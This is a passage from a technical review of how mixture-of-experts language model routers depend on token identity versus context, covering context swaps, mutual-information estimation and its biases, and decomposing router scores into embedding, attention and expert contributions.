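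Even matched sentences differ in at least one word, and in "marinated lamb" that word comes directly before the target. Attention might pass information about "marinated" to the router whatever noun came next. The remaining control is therefore to put an unambiguous word in the same contexts. The word must make sense in both, so it is hard to find when the clue is an adjective and easier when the clue comes a sentence earlier. After a sentence about fishing or one about a loan, the text could continue with "She pointed to the bank" or "She pointed to the car". This also makes the last words before the target identical.

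In an example with invented numbers, "bank" has a routing overlap of 0.60 between two fishing contexts and 0.50 between a fishing context and a loan context, a difference of 0.10. "Car", which has the same sense in all of these contexts, has overlaps of 0.62 and 0.54, a baseline difference of 0.08. This leaves only 0.02 to attribute to the ambiguity of "bank". The baseline should be an average over several unambiguous words of similar frequency, since any single word may be atypical.

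The length of the context also matters. *MoVE* (Li, 2026) compared two sentences that used a word in the same sense with a third that used it in a different sense, in short, medium and long contexts. Its model weights several stored vectors for each token, a mechanism similar to expert selection but not the same, and Li describes the findings as preliminary. For "bank" in long contexts, the weights differed by 0.104 between senses and 0.051 within a sense. For "bat" in short contexts, they differed more within a sense than between senses. For "watch" as a noun and as a verb, the difference was clear even in short contexts (0.162 between senses and 0.074 within one), which suggests that this model needs less text to pick up grammar than meaning.

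The short-context result for "bat" would have looked like sensitivity to meaning without the same-sense pair. But one such pair per word is not enough, because two sentences about river banks may also share a topic.

*RAW-C* also allows a finer test than sorting pairs into "same" and "different", because people rated how related the two uses in each pair were, from 1 to 5. Of the 112 words, 38 have unrelated senses, like the two meanings of "bat", and 74 have related ones. If routing follows meaning, overlap should rise with the relatedness rating even among the different-sense pairs. Pairs with more similar meanings may also have more similar topics, so this test would still need the unambiguous words for comparison.

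## Mutual information between routing, token and context

A context swap compares two routing decisions at a time, whereas mutual information is calculated over a whole body of text. It measures how much the token reveals about the choice of expert, and how much the context adds. Both amounts are in bits, so they can be compared directly.

### Entropy and the chain rule

Let T be the token type, C its context, and E the expert with the highest router score in a given layer. Entropy measures how uncertain E is before one knows anything about the text:

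H(E) = −Σ p(e) · log₂ p(e), summed over experts

It is 0 if the router always picks the same expert, and 6 bits if 64 experts are equally likely (log₂ 64). Conditional entropy, H(E|T), is the uncertainty that remains once the token type is known. To calculate it, a researcher takes the entropy of E among the occurrences of each token type and averages the results, weighting each type by its frequency. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

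I(E;T) = H(E) − H(E|T)

Conditional mutual information is the further reduction from knowing the context as well:

I(E;C|T) = H(E|T) − H(E|T,C)

Adding the last two equations gives the chain rule:

I(E;T,C) = I(E;T) + I(E;C|T)

The left side is the total information that the token and context together give about the expert. On the right, I(E;T) is the token term and I(E;C|T) is the context term.

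Suppose a text consists of equal numbers of commas and full stops. The router sends every comma to expert 1. It sends full stops that end a sentence to expert 1 and full stops inside a number to expert 2, and the two kinds are equally common. Expert 1 gets three quarters of the tokens, so H(E) is 0.811 bits. A comma leaves no uncertainty about the expert and a full stop leaves 1 bit, so H(E|T) is 0.5 bits. The token term is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, and the context accounts for the other 0.5 bits.

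### Measuring the context term without describing the context

Contexts are long and almost never repeat, so nobody can tabulate experts by context. For an ordinary router this turns out to be unnecessary. As Wang and colleagues point out, the token and its context determine the hidden state, which in turn determines the experts. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, likewise treat routing as a fixed function of the text, apart from occasional changes caused by rounding. Once token and context are both known, no uncertainty remains. H(E|T,C) is therefore 0, and

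I(E;C|T) = H(E|T)

If two occurrences of the same token type go to different experts, the difference must come from their contexts, as in a context swap. Counting how often each token type goes to each expert in ordinary text is therefore enough to estimate the context term. The estimate combines the effects of every kind of context, including position, so it cannot show which feature of the context matters.

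The shortcut fails when something besides the visible text affects the choice. The full equation is

H(E|T) = I(E;C|T) + H(E|T,C)

and the shortcut counts the last term as context. Random noise in the router has this effect, and so do rounding differences at near-ties. Repeated runs on the same text can measure the last term. If H(E|T) is 0.9 bits and repeated runs vary by 0.1 bits, the context contributes 0.8.

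Capacity limits cause the same problem unless the researcher records the router's choices before the model drops any tokens. Recording them early doesn't help with expert-choice routing, which Zhang and colleagues describe. In this design, each expert selects a fixed number of tokens from the input, so a token's experts can depend on later tokens that compete for the same places.

The definition of E matters too when the model runs several experts. One option is to pick one of the *k* selected experts at random, with equal probability, as *DuoMI* does in its definitions. The random pick itself then adds log₂ k bits of uncertainty that have nothing to do with context, so

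I(E;C|T) = H(E|T) − log₂ k

OLMoE routes each token to eight experts. If one of the eight is picked uniformly at random, H(E|T) is 3 bits even for a perfectly intrinsic router. Unless these 3 bits are subtracted, half of the 6-bit maximum would look like an effect of context. The amount to subtract is smaller if the pick follows the router's weights instead. *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (2026), which models the router as a noisy communication channel, gives log k as the upper limit.

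A researcher may also replace the full context with a coarse label, such as the document's domain. The shortcut doesn't apply to the label, because the router can still send the same token to different experts in two legal documents. If H(E|T) is 0.9 bits and the domain accounts for 0.2 of them, the other 0.7 mostly reflect differences between contexts within a domain. The 0.2 therefore doesn't show that context has little influence.

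### When tokens and contexts go together

In ordinary text, the token term can be well above zero even if the router ignores the token. Suppose a text contains only the tokens "=" and "and", in equal numbers, and half of it is code and half is prose. Token and context agree 80% of the time:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| "=" | 40% | 10% |
| "and" | 10% | 40% |

The router sends everything in code to expert 1 and everything in prose to expert 2, whatever the token. Both experts get half of the tokens, so H(E) is 1 bit. But an "=" goes to expert 1 in 80% of cases, and an "and" goes to expert 2 in 80%. The remaining uncertainty is

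H(E|T) = −0.8 · log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 · log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits

The token term is therefore 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. Because the token is correlated with the context, more than a quarter of the choice appears to come from the token, even though the router never uses it.

In a balanced swap, every token appears equally often in every context, so the token carries no information about the context. Each token then goes to each expert half of the time, so the token term is 0 and the context term is 1 bit. However, rare combinations of token and context get as much weight as common ones, so the result describes the router's behaviour on the designed texts and not on ordinary ones.

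A context term above zero, after allowing for noise, is evidence that context affects routing, but a token term above zero is not evidence that the token does. If the router followed the token alone, each token type would always go to the same expert, and H(E|T) would be 0 even in ordinary text.

A context term of zero is little evidence that the router ignores context when tokens and contexts always occur together. If token and context always agreed in the example, the token term would be 1 bit and the context term 0, even though the router still followed only the context. The token "def" has this problem because it hardly ever appears outside Python.

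### Order, redundancy and synergy

The chain rule also works with the context first:

I(E;T,C) = I(E;C) + I(E;T|C)

Both orders give the same total but can split it very differently. The table applies them to the example above, to a router that follows the token instead, and to a case explained below. All figures are in bits.

| Router and text | Token alone | Context added | Context alone | Token added |
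|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows context, ordinary text | 0.278 | 0.722 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows context, balanced swap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows token, ordinary text | 1 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.722 |
| Follows the combination, balanced swap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the token and the context each provide the same 0.278 bits of information about the expert. This overlap is called redundancy, and it is counted under whichever variable comes first. A study that reports only the token term, or only the information between experts and domains, therefore attributes the redundancy to the variable it measured.

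The last row shows the opposite, called synergy. Suppose the router sends a token to expert 1 when the token suits its context ("=" in code or "and" in prose) and to expert 2 when it doesn't. This rule is an exclusive-or. Knowing only that the token is "=" doesn't help predict the expert, since half of the cases are in code and half in prose. Knowing only that the context is code doesn't help either. The token and context together determine the expert, so each alone carries 0 bits of information about it and the pair carries 1. A researcher who measured the token and the context separately would conclude that neither affects routing.

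The exclusive-or is an extreme case, but *DuoMI* describes a similar pattern in models that pass each token through the same pool of experts twice. Both passes can use every expert equally often even when every token goes to entirely different experts on the second pass. The pass then gives 0 bits of information about the expert on its own, but 1 bit when the token and its context are already known.

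Milder synergy is easy to produce. In the earlier table, where an expert ran only for token A in context 1, the token alone gives 0.311 bits about whether the expert runs, and so does the context. Together they give 0.811 bits, of which 0.189 (23%) require both. In the analysis of variance for the same table, the interaction accounted for a third of the variance, so percentages from the two methods are not interchangeable.

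Subtracting one context figure from the other shows which effect is larger:

I(E;C|T) − I(E;C) = synergy − redundancy

The result is −0.278 in the first row and +1 in the last. If a router shows both effects, they partly cancel, and this difference cannot separate them. In a balanced swap the difference is never negative, because token and context are then independent.

### Estimation from a finite text

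The usual estimate puts observed frequencies into the formulas in place of the true probabilities. With limited text, this makes mutual information too high. Even if the router ignored the token, each token type would by chance go to some experts more often than others, and the formula would count that as information. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives the approximate size of the error. For expert and token type it is

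bias of I(E;T) ≈ (experts − 1)(types − 1) / (2n) nats

where *n* is the number of tokens and a nat is a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits. With 64 experts, 1,000 token types and a million tokens, the bias is 63 × 999 / 2,000,000 = 0.031 nats, or 0.045 bits. This is under 1% of the 6-bit maximum.

The bias is more serious when the true mutual information is small. In one of Bâ's examples, about drivers' ages and insurance claims, the bias with 100 records is about three times the true value.

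Conditional entropy has the opposite bias. By Bâ's formula, H(E|T) is underestimated by types × (experts − 1) / (2n), which is again 0.031 nats here. A small sample inflates the token term and shrinks the context term by nearly the same amount, and both errors make routing look more intrinsic than it is. Rare token types are the main cause. A type that occurs once has an estimated entropy of 0 whatever the router does, and the estimate for one that occurs ten times cannot exceed 3.3 bits.

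Subtracting the expected bias is a standard correction, also used in *Ranking by Dependence* (2012), but it needs plenty of data for each cell of the table. With 50,000 token types instead of 1,000, the formula gives a bias of 1.6 nats, more than a third of the maximum, and is no longer reliable. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tested four corrections, including this one, on data from neural networks. Where the data were sparse, subtracting the expected bias lowered the estimates by 3.7 bits on average, and some fell to about −3 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. The other corrections also failed, but their errors were harder to notice.

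The formula can also subtract too much, because it assumes that every expert could receive every token type. A largely intrinsic router leaves most cells of the table permanently empty. It is safer to keep only frequent token types, report how much of the text they cover, and repeat the calculation on half of the data. If H(E|T) rises noticeably from the half sample to the full sample, the full sample is still too small.

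Adding a context label brings back the upward bias. With ten domains, the estimated mutual information between expert and domain, given token type, has a bias of roughly 1,000 × 63 × 9 / 2,000,000 = 0.28 nats, nine times the earlier figure for the same million tokens. *MCIR* (2026) similarly warns that sparsity and bias can become substantial as the number of conditioning variables grows.

### Sets of experts and expert paths

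The number of possible outcomes grows very quickly if E stands for the whole set of selected experts. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 of 32 experts, as gpt-oss-20b does in each layer, and over 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 of 64. For gpt-oss-20b with 1,000 token types and a million tokens, the bias formula gives 18 nats, which is impossible because the entropy of the set cannot exceed 10.5 nats.

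Entropy is even harder to estimate for expert paths. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) recorded the top-scoring expert in each of 24 layers with 16 experts, which allows about 10²⁹ paths. They found 6.26 million different paths in 7.18 million tokens, so most paths occurred only once. The estimated entropy was 22.20 bits, close to the 22.78 bits it would be if every token had taken a different path. The estimate may therefore reflect the sample size more than the model.

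Mutual information calculated from such data would be meaningless. If nearly every path occurs only once, the path almost always determines the token in the sample, so the estimated token term approaches the entropy of the tokens even if the router ignores token identity.

A simpler variable, whether a given expert ran, avoids the problem because it has only two outcomes. For 1,000 token types and a million tokens, the bias falls to 0.0005 nats. Adding up the conditional entropies of all the experts overstates the uncertainty about the set, because the limit of *k* experts per token makes their selections dependent, but the figures for single experts are sound. Using only the top-scoring expert is also simple, though it ignores changes among the others. The random pick among selected experts uses all of them but discards information about which ones run together.

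### Shuffling and resampling by document

Shuffling estimates the chance level of the token term without a formula. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the recorded expert assignments among the tokens and recalculates the mutual information. This keeps the number of tokens per expert the same but breaks any link between expert and token type. *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses this method to measure how well experts match clusters of related tokens, and reports the excess over the shuffled value.

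Measuring the effect of a context label given the token type requires shuffling expert assignments only within each token type. For example, the assignments of "bank" tokens are shuffled only among themselves. This preserves how often the router sends "bank" to each expert and how often "bank" appears in each domain, so any information left after subtracting the shuffled value reflects the link between expert and domain.

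Both versions treat token occurrences as independent, but occurrences in the same document are not. Again, taking one occurrence of each token type per document solves this, but it discards data. If each document has a single label, another option is to shuffle labels between whole documents. That also breaks the link between domain and vocabulary, so it tests whether routing differs between domains at all, not whether it differs for a fixed token.

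Resampling by document gives a margin of error. The researcher draws documents at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, then recalculates the estimates and repeats the process. A resample contains duplicates, so its entropy tends to be lower than the original sample's, just as the original sample's entropy tends to be lower than the true value. *Understanding confounding effects in linguistic coordination* (2014), a study of how speakers adapt to each other's style, estimates the second gap from the first and corrects for it.

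### Token and expert in a 256-expert model

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, measured the mutual information between token and expert in small models trained on Wikipedia articles, with 256 experts in each of four layers. They compared an ordinary linear router with a cosine router, which scores experts by the angle between vectors. The normalised mutual information, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.512 for the linear router and 0.515 for the cosine router, averaged over layers and three training runs. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs (0.006).

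The study normalises the mutual information by dividing it by some combination of H(E) and H(T), but doesn't specify which, so a value near 0.5 doesn't show that the token accounts for half of the routing. If H(E) were 8 bits and H(T) were 10, a value of 0.515 would mean 4.1 bits with the smaller entropy as divisor and 5.2 bits with the larger. With their average as divisor, a common choice, even a perfectly intrinsic router would reach only 0.89.

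The study gives no chance level either. With 32,000 token types and 256 experts, the table has about 8 million cells, far more than the validation text could fill, so the value would be well above zero by chance. This affects the comparison between the two routers less, because both have the same number of experts and used the same text.

One experiment by Ternovtsii and Bilak came close to measuring the context term. They put each of 100 multi-token words into ten sentences and counted how often the tokens of one word went to the same top expert. The same data could be used to measure how often each token changed experts between sentences. Ten occurrences per token are too few to estimate entropy well with 256 experts, but enough to estimate an average overlap.

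### Linguistic categories in bilingual models

Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026), in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, measured the mutual information between experts and three linguistic categories. The lexical category consisted mainly of irregular forms, such as "became", the grammatical category of regular past tenses and auxiliaries, and the syntactic category of words that shape clauses, such as "because". They trained their main model, which had eight experts in each of four expert layers, on English first and then on a growing share of German. They tested it on 12,000 sentences, each with one marked word, and averaged the router's probabilities for all eight experts instead of counting which experts it selected.

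| Layer | Information on category | After shuffling | Given the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0520 | 0.0004 | 0.0935 |
| 3 | 0.0384 | 0.0003 | 0.0639 |
| 5 | 0.1148 | 0.0003 | 0.1235 |
| 7 | 0.0207 | 0.0001 | 0.0312 |

The figures seem to be in nats. If so, the peak of 0.1148 is about a tenth of the 1.10 nats needed to identify one of three equally common categories. The shuffled column comes from a permutation test that reassigned category labels between sentences 1,000 times. No shuffle reached the observed value in any layer.

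Sampling error among the sentences therefore cannot explain the result, but differences between the particular tokens in each category could. The 3,000 English sentences with subordinating conjunctions contain only 21 different marked tokens, and those with auxiliaries contain 17. Even a purely intrinsic router would favour different experts for these two sets of tokens, so its choices would carry information about category. Shuffling sentences misses this because it treats the 3,000 sentences as independent evidence. A stricter test would reassign labels between token types, keeping all occurrences of a word together. This matters because a control model whose router kept its random starting weights throughout training still reached a mutual information of 0.0274 in layer 5, about ninety times the shuffled value for the main model.

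Gopinath and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between expert and category given the language, to check that the result was not just a separation of English from German. Each language has the same number of sentences in each category, so language carries no information about category. The result therefore could not have been just a separation of languages, and the conditional figure could not have been lower than the pooled one. The rise from 0.0520 to 0.0935 in layer 1 still shows synergy. The experts that indicate a category differ between the languages, so the expert provides more information about the category once the language is known.

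None of this measures the effect of context, because the category depends mostly on the marked word, not the surrounding text. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully separate category from token identity. As with part of speech, separating them would require words that occur in more than one category.

### Selection entropy and text recovery in gpt-oss-20b

Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the entropy of the set of experts selected in each layer of gpt-oss-20b, using web text cut into pieces of 32 tokens. The entropies of the 24 layers add up to 206 bits, an average of 8.6 bits per layer, compared with a maximum of 15.1 if all sets were equally likely. The sum exceeds the entropy of the whole routing path because the layers carry overlapping information. Layers 1 to 7 share a lot of information with one another, while layers around the 11th share less with early or late layers.

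They then trained networks to recover the text from the experts alone. A network given only one token's experts, in all 24 layers, identified the token 63.1% of the time. Another, given the experts for all 32 tokens in the piece, identified 91.2% of the tokens.

The first result shows that a token's experts carry a great deal of information about its identity, but it doesn't limit how much context can also influence routing. Even perfect recovery from a vocabulary of 201,088 types requires at most 17.6 bits, and the path may contain many more. The gain from 63.1% to 91.2% has two possible sources. The experts of later tokens may carry information about an earlier token, which would be an effect of context on routing. The second network may also have learned to guess a token from its neighbours, which would work even if routing were purely intrinsic.

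### Whether anyone has measured the context term

No published study appears to report I(E;C|T), the mutual information between expert and context given the token. Chen and colleagues held a token fixed and found traces of the context in the routing, but they fixed the token the model produced rather than the one the router was processing. The conditional information in *DuoMI* treats the token and its context as a single variable, so it cannot separate them.

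Other published figures allow rough lower limits on how much context contributes to routing. In the model that Gu and colleagues studied, the path entropy is at least about 22.2 bits, since the estimate tends to be too low. The vocabulary has 32,000 types, so token identity can account for at most 15 bits. At least 7 bits must therefore come from context, or in part from rounding differences. Spread over 24 layers, this is only about 0.3 bits per layer, out of a maximum of 4. The true value could be much higher, because the sample was too small to measure it.

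Routing overlap gives a limit for single layers. If two random occurrences of the same token type share a fraction *q* of their experts on average, then for an expert picked at random from the selected set

I(E;C|T) ≥ −log₂ q

This holds because entropy is at least −log₂ of the probability that two independent picks match, so an overlap of 0.5 implies at least 1 bit of entropy.

Hayashi and colleagues compared routing for the same token in different programs and report Jaccard overlaps of 0.709 in layer 0 and 0.433 in layer 26, which correspond to routing overlaps of about 0.83 and 0.60. These give limits of 0.27 bits in layer 0 and 0.73 bits in layer 26, out of a possible 5 bits when the router selects 8 of 256 experts. The limits are approximate because the study did not pair tokens at random, and they are probably low because all the programs answered the same prompt.

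The context term could be measured directly from data that Nuriyev and Kulp have already released, which pair tokens with their experts in every layer. Grouping those records by token type and calculating H(E|T) for each expert would give the term for each layer, at least for contexts of up to 31 earlier tokens.

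## Splitting router scores into embedding, attention and expert contributions

Context swaps and mutual information both relate a model's input text to the experts that run, without examining how the router computes its scores. Because the router is linear, a researcher can also split each score into contributions from the embedding, attention and earlier experts. Li and colleagues worked out this decomposition and applied it to four models. It needs no training and only one run of the model per text.

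### Deriving the component scores

Written out in full, the running sum that reaches the router in layer L, before rescaling, is

z = x + (a₀ + … + a_L) + (m₀ + … + m_(L−1))

Here *x* is the embedding, each *a* is the output of an attention layer, and each *m* is the output of an expert layer. Layers are numbered from 0.

The rescaling step in these models multiplies each number in *z* by a learned constant and divides everything by the root mean square of *z*. An expert's router score is then

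s = w · (γ ⊙ z) / RMS(z)

where *w* is the expert's row in the router matrix, γ is the list of learned constants, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. Without the division, it would be easy to split the score, because one could multiply each term separately and add up the results. The divisor is the difficulty, since it depends on all the terms at once. Li and colleagues calculate it from the whole hidden state and then hold it fixed, which gives each contributor *c* a component score:

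component score = w · (γ ⊙ c) / RMS(z)

Every contributor gets one component score per expert, and for each expert they add up exactly to the router score.

In the toy model from the first section, the embedding of "apple" was (4, 4), attention added (3, −3) after a recipe, and the root mean square was 5. The embedding's component scores for the three experts are 1.6, 0.8 and 0.8, and attention's are 0, 0.6 and −0.6. They add up to the earlier scores of 1.6, 1.4 and 0.2. After program code, attention's component scores are 0, −0.6 and 0.6. The embedding ranks expert 1 first and ties experts 2 and 3 in both contexts, so attention determines which of those two ranks higher.

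For some routers, the split needs one more term. Nuriyev and Kulp describe how the router of gpt-oss-20b adds a fixed number, or bias, to each expert's score. The bias is the same for every token and context, so it is not part of the embedding, attention or expert contributions.

### Heads, source positions and single experts

Each attention layer has several heads, each with its own attention weights. A head's output is a sum over the positions it reads from, so an attention layer's component score splits into one score for each head and source position. An expert layer's component score likewise splits into one score for each expert that ran. At the 32nd token of a text, OLMoE's last router receives 8,192 contributions from attention (16 layers × 16 heads × 32 positions) and 120 from earlier experts (15 layers × 8 experts). Li and colleagues point out that an expert's score could be split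 further into scores for single neurons, but they did not do so.

They tried the finest level for attention on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They first found the heads in OLMoE that help supply the missing name. At the final "to", the contribution these heads carried from "Mary" to the last router's scores differed noticeably between experts, while their contribution from the first "John" hardly differed. The decomposition can therefore trace part of a routing decision to one earlier word, but it takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the heads attended to "Mary".

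### Variance as a measure of influence

Suppose a router chooses one of two experts, and the component scores for some token are as follows:

| Contributor | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Attention | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| Earlier experts | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0025 |
| Router score | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.16 |

The embedding favours expert 1 by 1.0. Attention favours expert 2 by 1.7 and the earlier experts favour it by 0.1, so expert 2 scores 0.8 higher.

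If the embedding contributed 7.0 and 6.0 instead, the router scores would be 6.9 and 7.7, and expert 2 would still win by 0.8. Adding the same amount to every expert's score doesn't change which expert wins, so a contributor's influence depends on how much its component scores differ between experts. Li and colleagues measure this by the variance of the component scores, which is their average squared distance from their mean. The variance is 0 if a contributor adds the same amount to every score, and it quadruples if all the contributor's component scores double.

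A contributor's output must have some length for its variance to be high, but a long output doesn't guarantee high variance. In OLMoE, the longest outputs came mostly from deep layers, which did not generally have the highest variance. Part of a long vector may point in directions that don't change the router's scores. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* separates out this part.

The sign of a component score does not by itself show whether the component favours an expert over the others. Li and colleagues treat a positive score as promoting an expert and a negative one as inhibiting it. But the earlier experts in the example add 0.1 to expert 1 and 0.2 to expert 2, so their positive contribution puts expert 1 further behind expert 2. Li and colleagues also find that attention layers mostly contribute negative scores, which they describe as long-range inhibition, but a contributor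 that lowers all scores equally inhibits no expert. Subtracting each contributor's mean score over the experts would remove this ambiguity.

Variance also doesn't reflect the top-k cut-off. When the router selects 8 of 64 experts, a contributor could have high variance only because it reorders experts that had no chance of being selected.

### Results in four models

Li and colleagues ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B on the first 32 tokens of up to 5,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web text. They calculated the variance at each token, averaged it over tokens and passages, and reported the unusual first token separately.

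The embedding's influence falls fast with depth, plausibly because the divisor grows. Song and Zhong (2023) found in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* that the average length of the hidden state increased more than 100-fold through the layers of GPT-2, an older model without experts.

In all four models, early attention layers had a comparatively strong influence on nearby routers. In OLMoE, the attention contribution with the highest variance was that of layer 0 to the router directly after it, and the variance of layer 0's contribution declined steadily for deeper routers.

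From layer 4 onwards in OLMoE (12 of its 16 routers), the outputs of earlier expert layers usually had a higher variance than attention outputs. Expert layers 1 and 4 stood out at nearly every later router, and Li and colleagues traced most of this to one expert in each layer, expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4. Both experts' influence peaked around layer 6 and again near layer 10. Expert 30 in layer 2 gained influence through to the last layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 92 in layer 2 had the strongest influence of any expert on all the following layers, whereas expert 68 in layer 1 mainly affected the next layer.

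Some of these are the "super experts" that Su and colleagues identified by their extreme outputs. Other super experts have little influence by this measure. One of the two in DeepSeek-V2-Lite ranked 55th out of the 64 experts in its layer. Leaving out the first token, the usual sink, may have contributed to this.

The pattern in OLMoE doesn't seem to depend much on the type of English text or on the number of experts per token. It was nearly the same on mathematics problems, and it persisted when Li and colleagues changed the number of experts per token from 8 to 4, 16 or 64.

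A different method also suggests that experts affect routing well beyond the next layer. Li, Tahara and Sei (2026), in *Beyond the Previous Layer*, predicted OLMoE's router scores from the experts selected in earlier layers. The previous layer alone explained 59.9% of the variance, and eleven layers explained 66.5%. The gains were larger in another model, JetMoE. This is weaker evidence of influence than the decomposition, because each layer's choices carry information about the token, and eleven layers may identify it better than one.

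### Setting one expert's contribution to zero

To check that variance reflects influence, Li and colleagues took the 64 experts in layer 1 of OLMoE one at a time, set that expert's component scores to zero in the routers of layers 5, 10 and 15, and ranked the experts in those layers again. They then averaged how many places the eight originally selected experts moved.

In layer 1, removing expert 9 changed the selected experts' ranks much more than removing any other expert did. Across all 64 experts, removing those with higher variance tended to cause a larger average change in rank, with Spearman correlations of 0.60 in layer 5, 0.71 in layer 10 and 0.58 in layer 15.

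The two measures are bound to agree to some extent because they use the same component scores. An expert that rarely runs contributes nothing for most tokens, which lowers both its variance and its effect on the ranking if the averages include those tokens. The ranking measure also counts an expert's move from first place to third, even though that expert still runs.

The two-expert example shows why the correlation need not be perfect. Removing attention would leave scores of 2.1 and 1.2, so expert 1 would win instead of expert 2. Removing the embedding would leave −0.1 and 1.7, so expert 2 would still win. The embedding's contribution has a substantial variance of 0.25, but removing it doesn't change the winner because it raised expert 1's score relative to expert 2's.

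### Contributors that cancel

Although the contributions sum to the router score, their variances need not sum to its variance. In the example, the three variances total 0.975, but the router score's variance is only 0.16 because the embedding and attention contributions partly cancel. Two large contributions could even cancel completely, and both would still look influential by variance.

Something like this may be happening in OLMoE. Li and colleagues replaced one expert's output with zeros and let the later layers respond. When they zeroed expert 9 in layer 1, the strong influence of layer 4 and the influence of layer 1 both vanished, so they concluded that expert 9 activates expert 14 in layer 4. When they zeroed expert 14 instead, only a faint trace of layer 1's influence remained.

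The second result is odd because layer 1 runs before expert 14, so layer 1's output was the same with or without expert 14. The rows of the later routers were also the same. By the formula for component scores, only the divisor can have changed, so the hidden state must have been larger without expert 14. Later layers may have written larger outputs as a result, or expert 14 may normally cancel much of what expert 9 has written. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes such erasure in a small language model, where a later component reads what an earlier one wrote to the hidden state and adds a negative version of it.

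Li and colleagues instead interpret the experiment as evidence that the two experts must act together to influence later routers. If the experts largely cancel each other out, their joint influence is much smaller than their separate variances suggest, and removing only one exaggerates its importance. Adding their component scores before calculating the variance would show which interpretation is right.

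For a whole layer, a simple remedy is to use covariance, which measures how closely a contributor's scores follow the final ones. A contributor's share is

share = covariance(component scores, router scores) / variance(router scores)

with both calculated over the experts. The shares always add up to 1. In the two-expert example, they are −1.25 for the embedding, 2.125 for attention and 0.125 for the earlier experts. The negative share correctly shows that the embedding opposed the outcome.

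### Fixed rescaling and indirect effects

Holding the divisor fixed causes less trouble for routing than one might expect. In general, removing one contributor makes the hidden state smaller, so the rescaling step enlarges all the others, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains. The resulting errors averaged about half the size of the true effect when *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) used a fixed divisor to estimate how much each attention head in GPT-2 contributes to the model's next-token scores.

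In a router without a bias, however, changing the divisor multiplies all the experts' scores by the same factor, so their ranking does not change. If attention contributed nothing in the toy model, the hidden state would be (4, 4) and its root mean square would be 4 instead of 5. Dividing by 4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 1, while dividing by the fixed 5 gives 1.6, 0.8 and 0.8, which rank the experts the same way. The divisor does matter for a router with a bias, because the bias is not rescaled, and for comparing variances between layers or contexts.

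A more serious limit is that component scores miss indirect effects, because they measure only what a contributor adds directly to the router's input. If attention in layer 0 brings in the word "river", an expert in layer 1 may add new information as a result, which may then change the router's scores in layer 5. The decomposition attributes this entire effect to the expert. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), which scores attention heads by their direct effect on a model's output, lists three sources of error for such scores: rescaling, later attention layers that amplify or cancel a contribution, and nonlinear processing by later feed-forward networks. It ranks the last as most severe for heads in early layers.

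In mixture-of-experts models, an early change can also alter which experts run later. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) predicted the effect of replacing one expert with another, and its predictions were more accurate when they accounted for changes in later routing. Information about the context may therefore reach a deep router through experts, so the low variance of attention in deep layers doesn't show that context has little effect there.

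The texts were also only 32 tokens long, so the average token had about 16 tokens before it, barely enough to establish a topic. Hayashi and colleagues found that routing for the same token kept diverging over 200 tokens after two programs had branched, so longer passages could give context more influence than Li and colleagues measured.

### Why embedding and attention do not equal token and context

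The embedding's component score comes close to measuring the effect of the token alone, closer than attention's comes to measuring the effect of context. A token's embedding always gives the same experts its highest component scores, and context can change only the size of those scores, through the divisor. When Li and colleagues plotted these scores for many tokens, words of the same part of speech tended to cluster. This must reflect similarities between the embeddings of different words, because "drink" has the same embedding as a noun and as a verb.

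But the token also affects the router through attention, which includes the token's own position. In the first layer, the value vector at that position depends only on the token, but its attention weight also depends on the context.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) shows how to split attention's output exactly into a part from the token's own position and a part from all the others. In BERT, an encoder, the other positions received 97% of the attention weight on average but accounted for 85% of the output by vector length. Their share fell to 19% when the analysis also included the vector that the token carries forward unchanged and the rescaling step. In RoBERTa, a similar model, the corresponding share was 16%. These averages are for single layers, so context can still build up over many layers.

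Decoder-only models show a similar tendency. *Exclusive Self Attention* (Zhai, 2026) found that attention in a 1.3-billion-parameter model gives relatively high weight to the token's own position. The attention output closely resembled what attention reads from that position alone, especially in deeper layers. Some of this similarity arises because neighbouring positions hold similar information, not from the token itself.

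At the first router, a researcher can mostly separate the token's effect from the effect of context by splitting attention's contribution to the scores by source position. The contribution from the token's own position counts as part of the token's effect, and the rest counts as context. This doesn't work in deeper layers, because the hidden state at the token's own position already contains context from earlier layers.

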